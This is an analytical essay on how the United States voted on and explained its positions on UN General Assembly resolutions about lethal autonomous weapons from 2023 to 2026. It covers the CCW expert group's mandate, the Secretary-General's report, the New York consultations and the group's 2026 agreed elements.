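Austria and a group of co-sponsors submitted the first draft on 11 October 2023. Its operative part, which contains a resolution's decisions and requests, had only four paragraphs. In the text that became the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the first paragraph stresses the urgent need to address the concerns these weapons raise, in particular through the GGE. In the second, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. The third extends the request for views to international organisations, the Red Cross, campaign groups, scientists and industry. The fourth puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

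The Assembly did not call for negotiations, create a new body or set a deadline for a treaty. It gave the CCW the leading role by naming the GGE in the resolution's first paragraph, but it did not call the CCW the only forum. Under the fourth paragraph, the Assembly would return to the subject in 2024 whatever happened in Geneva.

Delegations had asked for separate votes on 11 paragraphs, seven from the preamble and all four operative ones. A separate vote lets a government show which parts of a text it dislikes and still support the whole. The UN General Assembly's official record, *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), shows that the United States voted for all 11 and for the complete draft. One of the 11 paragraphs affirms that international human rights law applies to autonomous weapons, as well as the law of armed conflict. American statements on these weapons rest almost entirely on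 the law of armed conflict, so Washington accepted a somewhat broader legal basis than it normally uses.

Some other supporters of the draft abstained on parts of it. Poland, which had co-sponsored the Draft Articles with the United States, abstained on three paragraphs of the preamble. South Africa abstained on the request for a report. Its delegate said that the CCW's parties had already made their views known, that states should respect the integrity of the GGE's work, and that the report would be expensive. The committee kept the request by 150 votes to none, with 16 abstentions.

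Before the vote, the American delegate, named in the record as Ms. Storsve, said the United States was "pleased to support" the draft, although some aspects needed refining. The Assembly's rules do not let sponsors explain their votes on their own proposals, so her explanation indicates that the United States was not a sponsor.

She said the report's purpose was to contribute to the GGE's work, and that it should be balanced, include the views of all UN members and take a pragmatic view of "opportunities for progress by consensus". She welcomed the chance for civil society to contribute. She called the CCW "a uniquely appropriate forum" and said the United States did not support "the creation of a parallel process" or any other effort to undermine the GGE's central role.

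She repeated that the time was not right for a treaty. But she pointed out that delegations had put more than 15 substantive proposals to the GGE in two years, some for binding rules, and that the United States had supported mandates that let the group consider them all. She described the clarification of existing law in the Draft Articles as "work that must be done before a legally binding instrument could be responsibly negotiated". That wording leaves a later treaty possible but does not commit the United States to anything.

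### Why a defender of the CCW could vote yes

A report is not binding and cannot compete with the GGE as a negotiating forum. It could help the group, since the Secretary-General would hear from governments that seldom attend meetings in Geneva. The draft also gave the GGE the leading role, so an American yes vote was consistent with what Washington had said about the CCW.

Voting no would have had political drawbacks. The United States would have joined Russia and Belarus in opposing a request for information, while the other six sponsors of the Draft Articles and nearly all of NATO voted for the resolution. A year earlier, it had also signed Austria's joint statement, which asked all UN members to intensify their work on the subject. These considerations probably mattered, though American officials did not give them as reasons.

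South Korea's delegate reasoned similarly. He voted yes and said the GGE should remain "the central and unique forum", adding that an arbitrary deadline would not help, especially while the parties were still discussing the group's next mandate. Argentina also voted yes and praised the GGE, but it had joined other states in proposing a binding protocol to the CCW.

The United States risked having others read its vote as support for more than the resolution itself. Egypt, which is not a party to the CCW, called the resolution a step towards more UN work on the subject. Its delegate said progress in the GGE had been "quite minimal" and blamed states that believed they could keep an absolute lead in these weapons. Indonesia welcomed a dialogue that included states outside the CCW. After the final vote, Human Rights Watch (2024) said that the countries that had voted yes should promote negotiations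 on a new treaty. Those countries included the United States, which had just said that it was too early to negotiate one.

The 164 votes in favour are therefore a poor measure of support for a treaty. They are an equally poor measure of dissatisfaction with the CCW, because several governments supported the resolution and defended the convention in the same speech.

### Russia's no vote

The Russian delegate, Belousov, spoke on the same morning as the American delegate. He called the GGE "the only and best forum". He said all the key states developing these weapons took part in it, and that it balanced humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. The United States had been making both points for years. But he also said the draft was "aimed at undermining" the group and was clearly intended to move the discussion to the United Nations.

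Belousov said that existing international law fully applied to autonomous weapons and did not need updating, and he opposed any binding instrument or moratorium. The United States instead held that states should first spell out how the law applies and could consider a treaty afterwards. Russia also objected to the draft's attention to risks, human rights and ethics. Belousov argued that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. American officials make a similar argument about precision but did not treat it as a reason to oppose the resolution.

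Russia's votes on individual paragraphs showed its objections more clearly than its speech did. It abstained on the request for governments' views and a report. It voted against two preamble paragraphs mentioning human rights and conferences held outside the UN, respectively. It also voted against inviting views from campaign groups and other outside bodies, and against putting the subject on the following year's agenda. Moscow could apparently tolerate a report based on governments' views, but it objected more strongly to outside participation, which it had also fought in Geneva, and to letting the Assembly return to the subject.

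Belousov greatly overstated the 2019 guiding principles when he claimed they confirmed that the GGE was the only and best forum. The word "uniquely" in the American speech also went beyond the text that states had agreed.

Still, Russia was partly right about where the resolution would lead. A year later the Assembly used the report as the basis for talks in New York. Those talks fell far short of treaty negotiations, but they took place outside the CCW. The United States may have thought the risk was small, or expected more influence over later texts if it voted with the majority.

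### The GGE's new mandate

Between the committee vote and the Assembly's final vote, the CCW's parties held their annual meeting in Geneva. The American delegate had told the First Committee she hoped the meeting would give the GGE a "strong mandate". The parties told the GGE to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. They asked it to submit a substantive report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026.

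The group now had a more definite task. Its instructions from December 2021 had been to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures", which could have meant almost anything. The United States had objected in 2021 that the word "instrument" suggested a treaty, but in 2023 it accepted the word with the qualification about its nature. By 2024 it was describing the mandate as "clear and robust" and as orienting the group "towards the ultimate goal of producing an instrument". The American position had changed, but it did not extend to a treaty.

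The qualification let the group agree on a rule and draft it without deciding whether it would be legally binding. For example, the group could agree that commanders must limit the area in which an autonomous weapon searches for targets. If the rule went into a protocol, it would be worded with "shall", and a state that joined the protocol and ignored the rule would break the law. In a political declaration, the wording would be "should", and a state that ignored it would face only criticism.

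The parties also did not specify in the mandate who would turn the set of elements into a finished agreement, or when. "Other possible measures" could include a collection of good practices, which Washington had wanted for years. Supporters and opponents of a treaty could therefore both accept the mandate, and they put off their main disagreement until 2026.

Austria's initiative may have helped to produce this result, though the evidence is mostly the timing. The committee had voted earlier the same month, and Norway's rival talks on cluster munitions seem to have had a similar effect in 2007. But the American delegate had already asked for a strong mandate, and the parties had to decide on the group's future work in any case.

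The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December. Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) names the United States among the supporters and Russia, India, Belarus and Mali as the four opponents. Niger, which had voted no in committee, was no longer among them. There were 12 fewer yes votes than in November, probably mainly because more members did not vote, rather than because governments changed their minds. The UN General Assembly's voting record counts 26 members that did not vote, compared with 16 in the committee. When the United States cast its second vote, it already had a GGE mandate it liked that ran until 2026, which must have made the decision easier.

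### What Washington thought the Assembly was for

The UN's disarmament office asked governments for their views on 1 February 2024, and the United States sent 16 pages. It called the GGE "uniquely suitable" and saw the Assembly's exercise as "a valuable opportunity to provide greater awareness of the ongoing work of the LAWS ..." and to supply views that would inform that work.

In this account, the Assembly publicises the Geneva talks and sends ideas to them. The United States did not suggest that the Assembly assess the GGE's progress, give it a deadline or take over if it failed. In its submission, it welcomed the resolution's recognition of the GGE and treated the report as another contribution to the group's discussions.

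In its warning about fragmentation, the United States in effect set two conditions for work outside the GGE. Such work should include every interested state, and decisions should need consensus. The Assembly meets the first condition better than the CCW does, because all 193 UN members can vote there, whereas about a third of them have not joined the convention and can attend the GGE only as observers. The Assembly fails the second condition because it decides by vote. The American case for preferring the GGE therefore depends mainly on consensus, although American officials usually mention inclusion too.

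The United States could answer that states outside the CCW are free to join it, and that most countries with advanced autonomous weapons already have. That is a fair reply for military powers, but less convincing for a small state that has no such weapons and fears that others might use them on its territory. If it joined, it would have a say, but any of those powers could still block a decision.

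Most of the submission was about weapons and law. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is broad enough to cover the Aegis system and the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against missiles. The submission said armed forces had used both for decades without controversy, and it repeated the warning that new bans could hold back weapons that spare civilians.

The United States also made a concession about definitions. It had long held that the GGE could work without an agreed definition, because the law of armed conflict covers every weapon, but it now wrote that the lack of agreement about which weapons were under discussion had led to "divergent perspectives about future outcomes". A government thinking of a missile defence system will naturally want different rules from one thinking of a drone that hunts people. This gives some support to Washington's preference for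 long expert meetings, since a vote can adopt a text without resolving such a disagreement. However, several states told the Secretary-General that they did not need an exact definition to begin negotiating, and others thought that they could agree on one while writing the prohibitions.

### The Secretary-General's report

The UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), dated 1 July, has 179 pages, most of them replies. Forty-three governments replied individually, including Palestine, an observer state. China, India, Israel and Russia all replied, although none of them had voted for the resolution. The replies therefore came from the main military powers as well as small states, which supports the American view that the Assembly could be useful to the GGE.

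The report summarises the replies without naming who held which view, and gives only rough counts such as "many" and "several". Many states considered the GGE the appropriate forum. Several thought it balanced humanitarian and defence interests, and several regretted its slow progress. Several feared that parallel processes could be counterproductive and cause fragmentation, which was the American argument. Several others saw advantages in wider participation and in links to related subjects, especially if talks elsewhere supported the GGE. The idea that the Assembly might start treaty negotiations itself appears only as a view that "was expressed", which in UN reports usually means that few supported it.

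In 2024, many governments that shared Washington's preference for the CCW as the forum for talks wanted to use it differently. In its reply, Argentina called the convention "the appropriate forum" and cited its ten years of experience and its technologically advanced members. It recalled that Argentina and 12 other states had proposed a sixth protocol to the CCW in July 2022 and revised it in May 2023, and that Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic had since joined them. Argentina also acknowledged that other forums might be better for including every country and for connecting the subject to matters such as cybersecurity.

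In the last part of the report, which gives his own conclusions, António Guterres called machines with the power and discretion to kill people "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, and would regulate the others. He and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly appealed for such a treaty on 5 October 2023, six days before Austria submitted its first draft resolution.

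The American delegate had asked for a balanced report. The summary of states' views was largely balanced, as it included the case for relying on existing law and the possible military benefits of autonomy. The conclusions took a position that Washington opposed, but this is unlikely to have surprised American diplomats, because Guterres had stated that position publicly before they voted to request the report.

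His target was also very hard to reconcile with the GGE's timetable. The group could take until the Review Conference in late 2026 to deliver its elements, which would leave states only weeks to turn them into a treaty before the year ended. Guterres asked the CCW's parties to fulfil the mandate as soon as possible. Even if the group had finished early, the parties would have needed a new consensus decision to begin negotiating.

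Guterres was more accommodating on the choice of forum. He urged states outside the CCW to join it, or at least to attend the GGE. He encouraged the Assembly to continue considering the subject and to remain "fully apprised" of the work in Geneva. He also suggested that states could hold informal consultations on the matters raised in the report. He offered the report as a reference for the GGE, which was the only use Washington had described, and also "for any future processes".

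### Informal consultations in New York

That autumn, Austria and its co-sponsors took up the suggestion. The ninth operative paragraph of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) provided for informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to states outside the CCW as well as to its members. Delegates could exchange views there but had no authority to negotiate a treaty or change the GGE's mandate, and the resolution continued to recognise the group's work.

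The 2024 resolution changed the preamble in a way that suited the American view of the law. The 2023 resolution said that international law "applies to autonomous weapons systems". The 2024 version says that it "applies in relation to" them and adds a mention of international criminal law. In its submission, the United States had complained that people easily make the mistake of thinking that a weapon itself must obey the law, when the obligations fall on states and individuals. The new phrase, whoever suggested it, is more accurate on that point.

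Consultations were more controversial in 2024 than a report had been in 2023, when no state voted against requesting one. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) gives the tallies for 19 paragraphs on which delegations voted separately. The ninth, on consultations, received the fewest yes votes, both in committee (131 to 4, with 20 abstentions) and in the full Assembly (134 to 3, with 21 abstentions).

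Those figures are lower than the 166 votes for the whole resolution partly because many delegations skip votes on single paragraphs. In the full Assembly, 158 states voted on the ninth paragraph and 184 on the complete text. The share that abstained was still higher on the paragraph, at 13 per cent compared with 8 per cent on the complete text. The tallies give only totals, so they do not show whether the United States supported every paragraph, as it had in 2023.

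The American yes vote is harder to explain in 2024 than in 2023, when Washington had said that it did not support a parallel process. The 2024 resolution's consultations in New York, on the same weapons but with a wider group of states, look at least somewhat like one. According to Reaching Critical Will, the United States gave an explanation of vote on behalf of a group of states. Its submission from earlier that year suggests how it could distinguish the consultations from a parallel process. It had welcomed the Assembly's first exercise as a way to publicise and inform the GGE's work, and the consultations would discuss the report from that exercise. The GGE would meanwhile keep its mandate, chair and consensus rule.

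Russia saw no such distinction. Its delegate said in the Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) that it was becoming "increasingly clear" that the sponsors' main aim was to open a parallel track under the pretext of inclusiveness. He saw no "added value" in the consultations because the GGE already covered the legal, technical and military questions and was open to states outside the CCW. He warned that a second venue could make it harder for the CCW's parties to narrow their differences. Russia voted against ten paragraphs, including the one on consultations.

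The warning about a second venue deserves serious consideration, and the United States had made much the same point about fragmentation. But the claim that the GGE already welcomed everyone was weak coming from Russia, which held up the CCW's annual meeting later that month in a dispute about observers.

India moved the other way, from voting against the first resolution to abstaining on the second, even though the second went further by asking for consultations rather than just a report. India said in *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2024) that the GGE was already addressing the full range of concerns in a comprehensive and inclusive way. The United States, India and Russia all preferred the GGE, but the United States voted for the second resolution, India abstained and Russia voted against it.

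Some American allies were also more cautious than Washington. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the 15 states that abstained in the full Assembly, including Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, all of which had voted for the first resolution in committee. All six border Russia or Ukraine, and four of them soon left the landmine treaty. The six may well have worried that the Assembly was moving towards limits on weapons they expected to need.

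Campaigners treated the vote as a step towards a treaty. Stop Killer Robots welcomed "resounding support" for the resolution in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and said that the talks in New York would include all states for the first time. The United States had voted for the same talks but still held that it was too early to negotiate a treaty and that the work belonged in the GGE.

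## 2025: Washington endorses the CCW but withdraws its support for the resolution

The United States kept its position on the forum in 2025, telling the First Committee on 23 October that the GGE was the best place for multilateral work on autonomous weapons. Two weeks later it voted against the third resolution on the subject, after voting for the first two. The new text left the work to the CCW and arranged no further meetings in New York, but the American delegate objected to wording about the GGE's work, to the consultations in May, and to another debate in 2026. By then the Trump administration had also rejected any UN control over artificial intelligence, though in comments on a different resolution.

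### Two days in New York

The consultations that the Assembly had arranged in 2024 took place at UN headquarters on 12 and 13 May 2025 (UNODA, 2025). Ninety-six states took part, about half of the UN's members. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states* calls the consultations the first international meeting at the UN in New York specifically on autonomous weapons. Acheson (2025), in *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them*, writes that the organisers achieved their two aims, which were to discuss more topics than the GGE does and to include delegations that do not attend it.

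The speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) shows that some governments took part more than others over the two days. After the opening speeches, in den Bosch briefed delegates on the GGE's work, and the United States spoke in the discussion that followed. It did not speak again in the sessions on law, humanitarian effects, security, technology and ethics. China, India and Israel also spoke only in that discussion, while Russia spoke once more, on law. Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico and campaign groups made many of the later speeches. Egypt and Nigeria, which have never ratified the CCW, also spoke.

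Many American allies joined a joint statement that the United States did not. The Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists 21 states behind it, including Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea, which had all sponsored the Draft Articles with Washington. The American absence alone proves little, since the United States often speaks only for itself, but in 2024 it had explained its vote on behalf of a group of states.

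Supporters of a treaty used the meeting to show broad demand for one. Stop Killer Robots (2025) told delegates that more than 120 states had publicly affirmed the need for a treaty, and that every state had to take part for it to address the weapons' full effects. Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, recalled her 2023 appeal with Guterres for negotiations but also saw "some progress" in the GGE, according to the ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025). On the first evening, Costa Rica, Nigeria and Sierra Leone held a reception with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

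Two days later, Reaching Critical Will ran a headline saying that the consultations "demonstrate wide support for a legally binding treaty" (*Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025)). The speeches were some evidence of that support, but the attendance of 96 states was not, because they included firm opponents of a treaty. The meeting mainly produced public statements.

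In November the American delegate said the consultations "were not helpful" and did not explain why. Washington had wanted the Assembly's work to inform the GGE, and may have felt that the consultations competed with the group more than they informed it, because they had a wider agenda and gave treaty supporters a large audience. But the agenda largely followed the headings of a report that the United States had voted to request, and the GGE's chair gave the first briefing.

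### Forty-two states are ready to negotiate

The more direct challenge to the American position came in Geneva, in the forum Washington preferred. At the GGE's September 2025 session, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on in den Bosch's rolling text and called on the group to begin, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

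The campaign counted more than 120 states that supported a treaty, but a government can support one in principle for years without accepting any particular draft. The 42 states had named the text they would start from. Their demand also answered one of Washington's main arguments for waiting, that states had not yet done the preparatory work. But even if all 42 belonged to the CCW, they would make up only about a third of its 128 parties.

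The American statement to the First Committee on 23 October, *Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2025), did not mention their demand. The delegate welcomed the year's GGE sessions, saying they had made "significant progress in reaching consensus on complex topics", and called the group "the best forum for multilateral work on LAWS". The delegate said all states should support the group "as it works to fulfill its current mandate", which did not extend to negotiations.

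The delegate also thanked Czechia for joining ten other states in endorsing the Draft Articles and invited more governments to do the same. The United States and six allies had sponsored that text in May 2023, so support had grown by four states in more than two years. The United States was still promoting its own non-binding text a few weeks after 42 states had offered to negotiate from the chair's text.

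Washington's statements about the forum changed little after the new administration took office in January. In 2024, under President Joe Biden, the United States had called the GGE "the best opportunity to advance international efforts on LAWS".

### An explanation before the vote

Austria and its co-sponsors had submitted their new draft, L.41, on 14 October. The committee planned to vote on it on 4 November but postponed the vote that morning because Austria had found what it called technical errors in two paragraphs of the preamble. The committee voted two days later, but the American delegate explained the US vote on 4 November anyway. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), the delegate said that the United States "voted against it".

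The corrections to the UN General Assembly draft of 14 October were not entirely technical. The draft listed international criminal law among the bodies of law that apply to autonomous weapons, and the corrected version left it out. The other correction replaced a phrase about global security and regional stability with "international peace and security". The United States voted for both corrected paragraphs, so these changes do not explain its opposition.

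On 6 November the committee adopted the draft by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The UN roll call lists the United States among the five against, with Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Israel, too, voted no for the first time. Delegations also voted separately on 11 paragraphs, of which the United States supported seven and opposed four. The table shows the most informative of these votes.

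| Part of the draft | Committee vote (for, against, abstaining) | United States | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International law applies, including human rights law (preamble, 2) | 140-0-9 | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| States should address military AI multilaterally (preamble, 8) | 140-2-8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notes Guterres's calls for treaty negotiations (preamble, 10) | 135-3-14 | No | No | Yes |
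| Appreciates the May consultations (preamble, 12) | 137-1-15 | No | Abstained | Yes |
| Encourages further exchanges among states (operative, 1) | 142-0-10 | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| Asks the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations" (operative, 3) | 135-5-13 | No | No | Abstained |
| Puts the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda (operative, 4) | 140-4-8 | No | No | Yes |
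| Whole draft | 156-5-8 | No | No | Yes |

The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/57 on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* again lists the United States among the opponents. Burundi, which had abstained in committee, was the sixth opponent. The resolution lost few other supporters after the American reversal, as the 2024 text had received 166 votes in the Assembly. Reaching Critical Will records that the four paragraphs Washington had opposed in committee drew the same number of votes against them in the Assembly.

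### What the United States could object to

The delegate said the United States was "deeply concerned" about the seventh paragraph of the preamble and the third operative paragraph, because their language did not reflect what states had agreed in the CCW. The complaint about the third paragraph has some basis, since the final UN General Assembly text omits several qualifications found in the GGE's 2023 mandate and adds a next step. The American explanation includes most of the omitted qualifications.

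| | GGE mandate of 2023 | Resolution 80/57, paragraph 3 | American explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Elements of an instrument, and other possible measures | Elements for an instrument | A future instrument and other measures |
| Method | By consensus | Not mentioned | Consensus among the parties |
| Legal form | Not to be prejudged | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Next step | Not mentioned | "Future negotiations" | "Further deliberations" |

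By this stage the United States accepted that the work might end in an instrument, but it did not want to say in advance that the next step would be to negotiate one. Israel made the same objection more openly on 6 November. Its delegate said the language "insinuates" that the GGE's work will lead to discussions on a legal framework. Russia accused the sponsors of trying to revise the group's mandate.

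The sponsors had a good answer. Their paragraph refers to elements developed "within the mandate" of the GGE, which arguably restores the missing qualifications. It also does not say that the negotiations should produce a treaty, and governments sometimes negotiate political declarations instead, as they did on explosive weapons in 2022. The paragraph is addressed to the CCW's parties, so the United States could still have vetoed any negotiating mandate.

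Washington's concern was more likely political. The Review Conference was a year away, and 42 states had just asked for negotiations. If the United States had voted for the paragraph, treaty supporters could have cited that vote the next time Washington opposed the word "negotiate".

The seventh paragraph of the preamble is a less obvious target, because it praises the GGE. It welcomes the group's "substantial progress", which the United States had itself praised on 23 October, and calls the rolling text "a significant milestone" towards fulfilling the mandate. The United States probably disliked the status this gave to the rolling text, which was the chair's draft and not yet agreed. No separate vote took place on the paragraph, although the United States was one of three states, with Iran and Russia, that requested votes on the resolution or parts of it.

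The delegate's other two objections concerned the Assembly's role. One was that the resolution endorsed the May consultations. The United States had supported the resolution that set them up, but it cast the only vote against the paragraph that noted them "with appreciation". Russia, which had opposed holding them, abstained.

The delegate's last objection was that the resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, when the CCW process would still be under way and the result of the Review Conference unknown. That was a reasonable concern for a government that did not want the Assembly to influence the conference. However, the committee had also voted shortly before a major CCW decision in November 2023, and the United States had then supported putting the subject on the following year's agenda.

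The 2025 text suited Washington better than the 2024 one in one respect, because it arranged no further consultations. It only encouraged states "to conduct further exchanges", without specifying where, and the United States voted for that paragraph. Another paragraph stressed the need to address autonomous weapons in the context of the CCW and to bring more states into the convention. Stop Killer Robots called the resolution "a modest approach" and was disappointed that it did not call for urgent negotiations on a treaty.

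### The same forum, a different vote

India's vote shows that a government could insist on the CCW and still support the resolution. India had opposed the first resolution in 2023 and abstained on the second, so by 2025 it and the United States had moved in opposite directions. After the vote on 6 November, India's delegate thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate called the CCW "the appropriate forum" and repeated the GGE's mandate almost word for word, including its consensus requirement and the phrase about not prejudging an instrument's nature.

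India abstained on the disputed wording in the third operative paragraph but voted for the whole text. It also abstained on the paragraph about human rights law, a subject it considered outside the committee's work. It supported the paragraphs on Guterres's calls for a treaty, the May consultations and the 2026 agenda, all of which the United States opposed. India's vote did not mean it had accepted a treaty.

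Several American allies took a similar approach. Britain spoke on 4 November for 15 states, including Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Poland. It said that any future negotiations had to take place within the CCW and "must not prejudge the nature of their outcome". The group stated how it understood the words "future negotiations". It also asked all CCW parties and observers to work for a consensus outcome in 2026. The American delegate made the same request in nearly the same words later that morning.

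Thirteen of the 15 then voted for the resolution, while Poland and Turkey abstained. Japan and South Korea abstained on the third operative paragraph, and Australia, Britain and Canada voted for that paragraph. None of the other known sponsors of the Draft Articles voted against the resolution. The United States could have protected its position the same way, by making its own statement and abstaining or voting no on the disputed paragraphs.

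China's abstention is another reason not to treat the vote as a measure of support for the forum or for a treaty. Its delegate supported both the CCW and a binding treaty, but said the draft widened the subject by confusing lethal autonomous weapons with autonomous weapons in general. China abstained on the whole text and on all 11 paragraphs. Iran had similar concerns about scope, also preferred the GGE, and abstained.

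### The rejection of UN control over AI

The objections to the wording explain why the United States opposed particular paragraphs, but not fully why it then opposed the whole resolution when allies with similar concerns supported it. One possible reason is the Trump administration's attitude to the UN and artificial intelligence.

Washington stated that attitude most clearly about another resolution, L.46, on military AI in general, in which the Assembly decided to convene informal exchanges among states in Geneva. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the exchanges would last three days in 2026 and that the United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. In 2025 it voted against L.46, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

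In its *Explanation of vote* on L.46, the United States said it "will reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warned that the resolution could be a first step towards a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology" and over American forces, and that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The warning greatly overstates what the resolution did, since its main new activity was a three-day discussion. The United States also welcomed engagement with other nations on military AI outside the UN.

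There is some reason to connect the two votes. The United States reversed its position on both subjects in the first session after the change of administration, and five of the six states that opposed resolution 80/57 in the Assembly also opposed L.46. The rejection of UN control is worded broadly enough to cover autonomous weapons, and the same explanation cites the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems as proof of high American standards.

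But in explaining its vote on L.41, the United States raised only objections about protecting the CCW process and did not mention sovereignty, innovation or UN control. It also voted for the paragraph on the importance of addressing AI and autonomy in the military domain multilaterally, which takes note of the Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI. Russia and Belarus voted against that paragraph. If the United States had opposed L.41 mainly to keep the UN away from AI, it would have had good reason to join them.

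The United States can support the CCW and still reject UN control, because it has a veto in the CCW but not in the General Assembly. A government that feared UN control over its weapons could therefore praise the GGE in October and oppose the Assembly's resolution in November without changing its view of either body. This makes the AI explanation plausible, but it is not evidence that the fear decided the vote.

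Washington's broader impatience with the Assembly's disarmament work may have mattered as much. In the same session the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the report of the UN Disarmament Commission, which it described as paralysed. It abstained on a proposed special session on disarmament because the meeting would be "both ineffective and costly", and it asked for a shorter First Committee session in 2026. After years of abstaining, it voted against the annual resolution on the Convention on Cluster Munitions because the text criticised states that had decided to withdraw.

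The stated objection to the wording is the best-documented reason for the American vote on L.41, and it fits the vote on the third operative paragraph well. Washington's changed attitude probably helped turn objections that India and Japan could set aside into a vote against the whole text. Impatience with the Assembly's meetings would also explain why the United States alone refused to note the May consultations with appreciation.

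## 2026: an agreed text, a fourth resolution and the Seventh Review Conference

In September 2026 the GGE agreed by consensus on a set of elements for an instrument on autonomous weapons, after the United States and Russia pressed for late deletions. At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, a clear majority then wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, while the United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding document and Russia refused to negotiate at all. Early on Saturday 21 November, the parties gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and left its legal form undecided.

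### The last drafting sessions

When the talks resumed in 2026, in den Bosch had one year left on the November 2023 mandate. He planned to open the March session with the rolling text and no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will. Delegations would comment on each part, then look for compromises where they disagreed. He hoped to send a finished text to the Review Conference and urged delegations not to raise new ideas.

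In consultations before the 2–6 March session, some participants complained that the draft no longer contained agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit systems that were unpredictable or did not allow meaningful human control.

Support for negotiating from the text still grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate from it. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, as well as 130 countries that supported a binding instrument in principle. If all of the 70-plus states belonged to the CCW, they made up more than half of its 128 parties.

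Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, cited a senior diplomat who thought the American position had hardened over the previous six months, roughly since the March session. Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, and Russia, India and Turkey supported that view. Her report for Reuters appeared on 4 September, the last day of the group's final session. A majority supported the draft that morning, but the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Three diplomats doubted that the group would agree, and one feared that delegates would run out of time or have to drop provisions they had discussed for years.

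The United States had also formally asked at least six countries to back its position on the draft. One diplomat took this as a sign that Washington was trying to reach consensus. That is plausible, since a government that only wanted to stop the text could have done so alone. But having allies also makes it politically easier to object, so the requests fit either aim.

A Washington Post report of 26 September gives the fullest account of the deletions, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays the Post's main finding, that American and Russian representatives removed several safeguards, including provisions on ethics and oversight. Delegates described other gaps at a meeting the week after the session. The table is based on the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review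 Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

| Missing or unfinished in the final text | Raised by |
|---|---|
| Ethical considerations | Panama |
| Practical guidance on applying human judgement and control | Panama |
| Legal reviews of weapons after modification | France, United States |
| Limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters | France |
| Technical details of testing and evaluation | France |
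| How accountability works in practice | France |
| How existing rules apply to the use of these weapons | United States |

Panama's complaint about ethics matches the reported American and Russian deletions. The other gaps are harder to attribute. Austria said that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and the American delegate said the group had lacked the time to agree on some topics.

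### What the group adopted

The GGE adopted its report on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The elements begin with a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, which describes the weapons covered. They affirm that the law of armed conflict applies, along with related prohibitions and regulations. They require human judgement and control, and explain how people exercise them. They also list ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. These all depend on people being able to understand the weapon's use and its likely effects in different circumstances. The last part covers responsibility and accountability.

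None of this binds any state. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the work should continue. It therefore left the dispute about negotiations to the conference.

In den Bosch called the elements "a monumental result". Austria found them "quite below our expectations" but a solid basis for negotiations. Both descriptions are defensible, because states that had argued about definitions for a decade now had an agreed one, but they got it partly by leaving out rules that many wanted.

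The American delegate praised the characterisation, saying it had "long eluded us", and also praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement. Those paragraphs look like a compromise. American policy uses the term human judgement and avoids "meaningful human control", while many treaty supporters insist on control. The group kept both words and explained how they relate. Italy added that people could exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly", which leaves room for a commander who sets limits in advance and does not approve each strike.

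The characterisation also removed one of Washington's main reasons for waiting, the disagreement about which weapons states were discussing. The American delegate now named other unfinished work, including how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. Treaty supporters could fairly complain that the preparations never seemed to end. The Americans could reply that the problem was real, since France also wanted more expert work on modified weapons, but France was willing to do that work as part of a negotiation.

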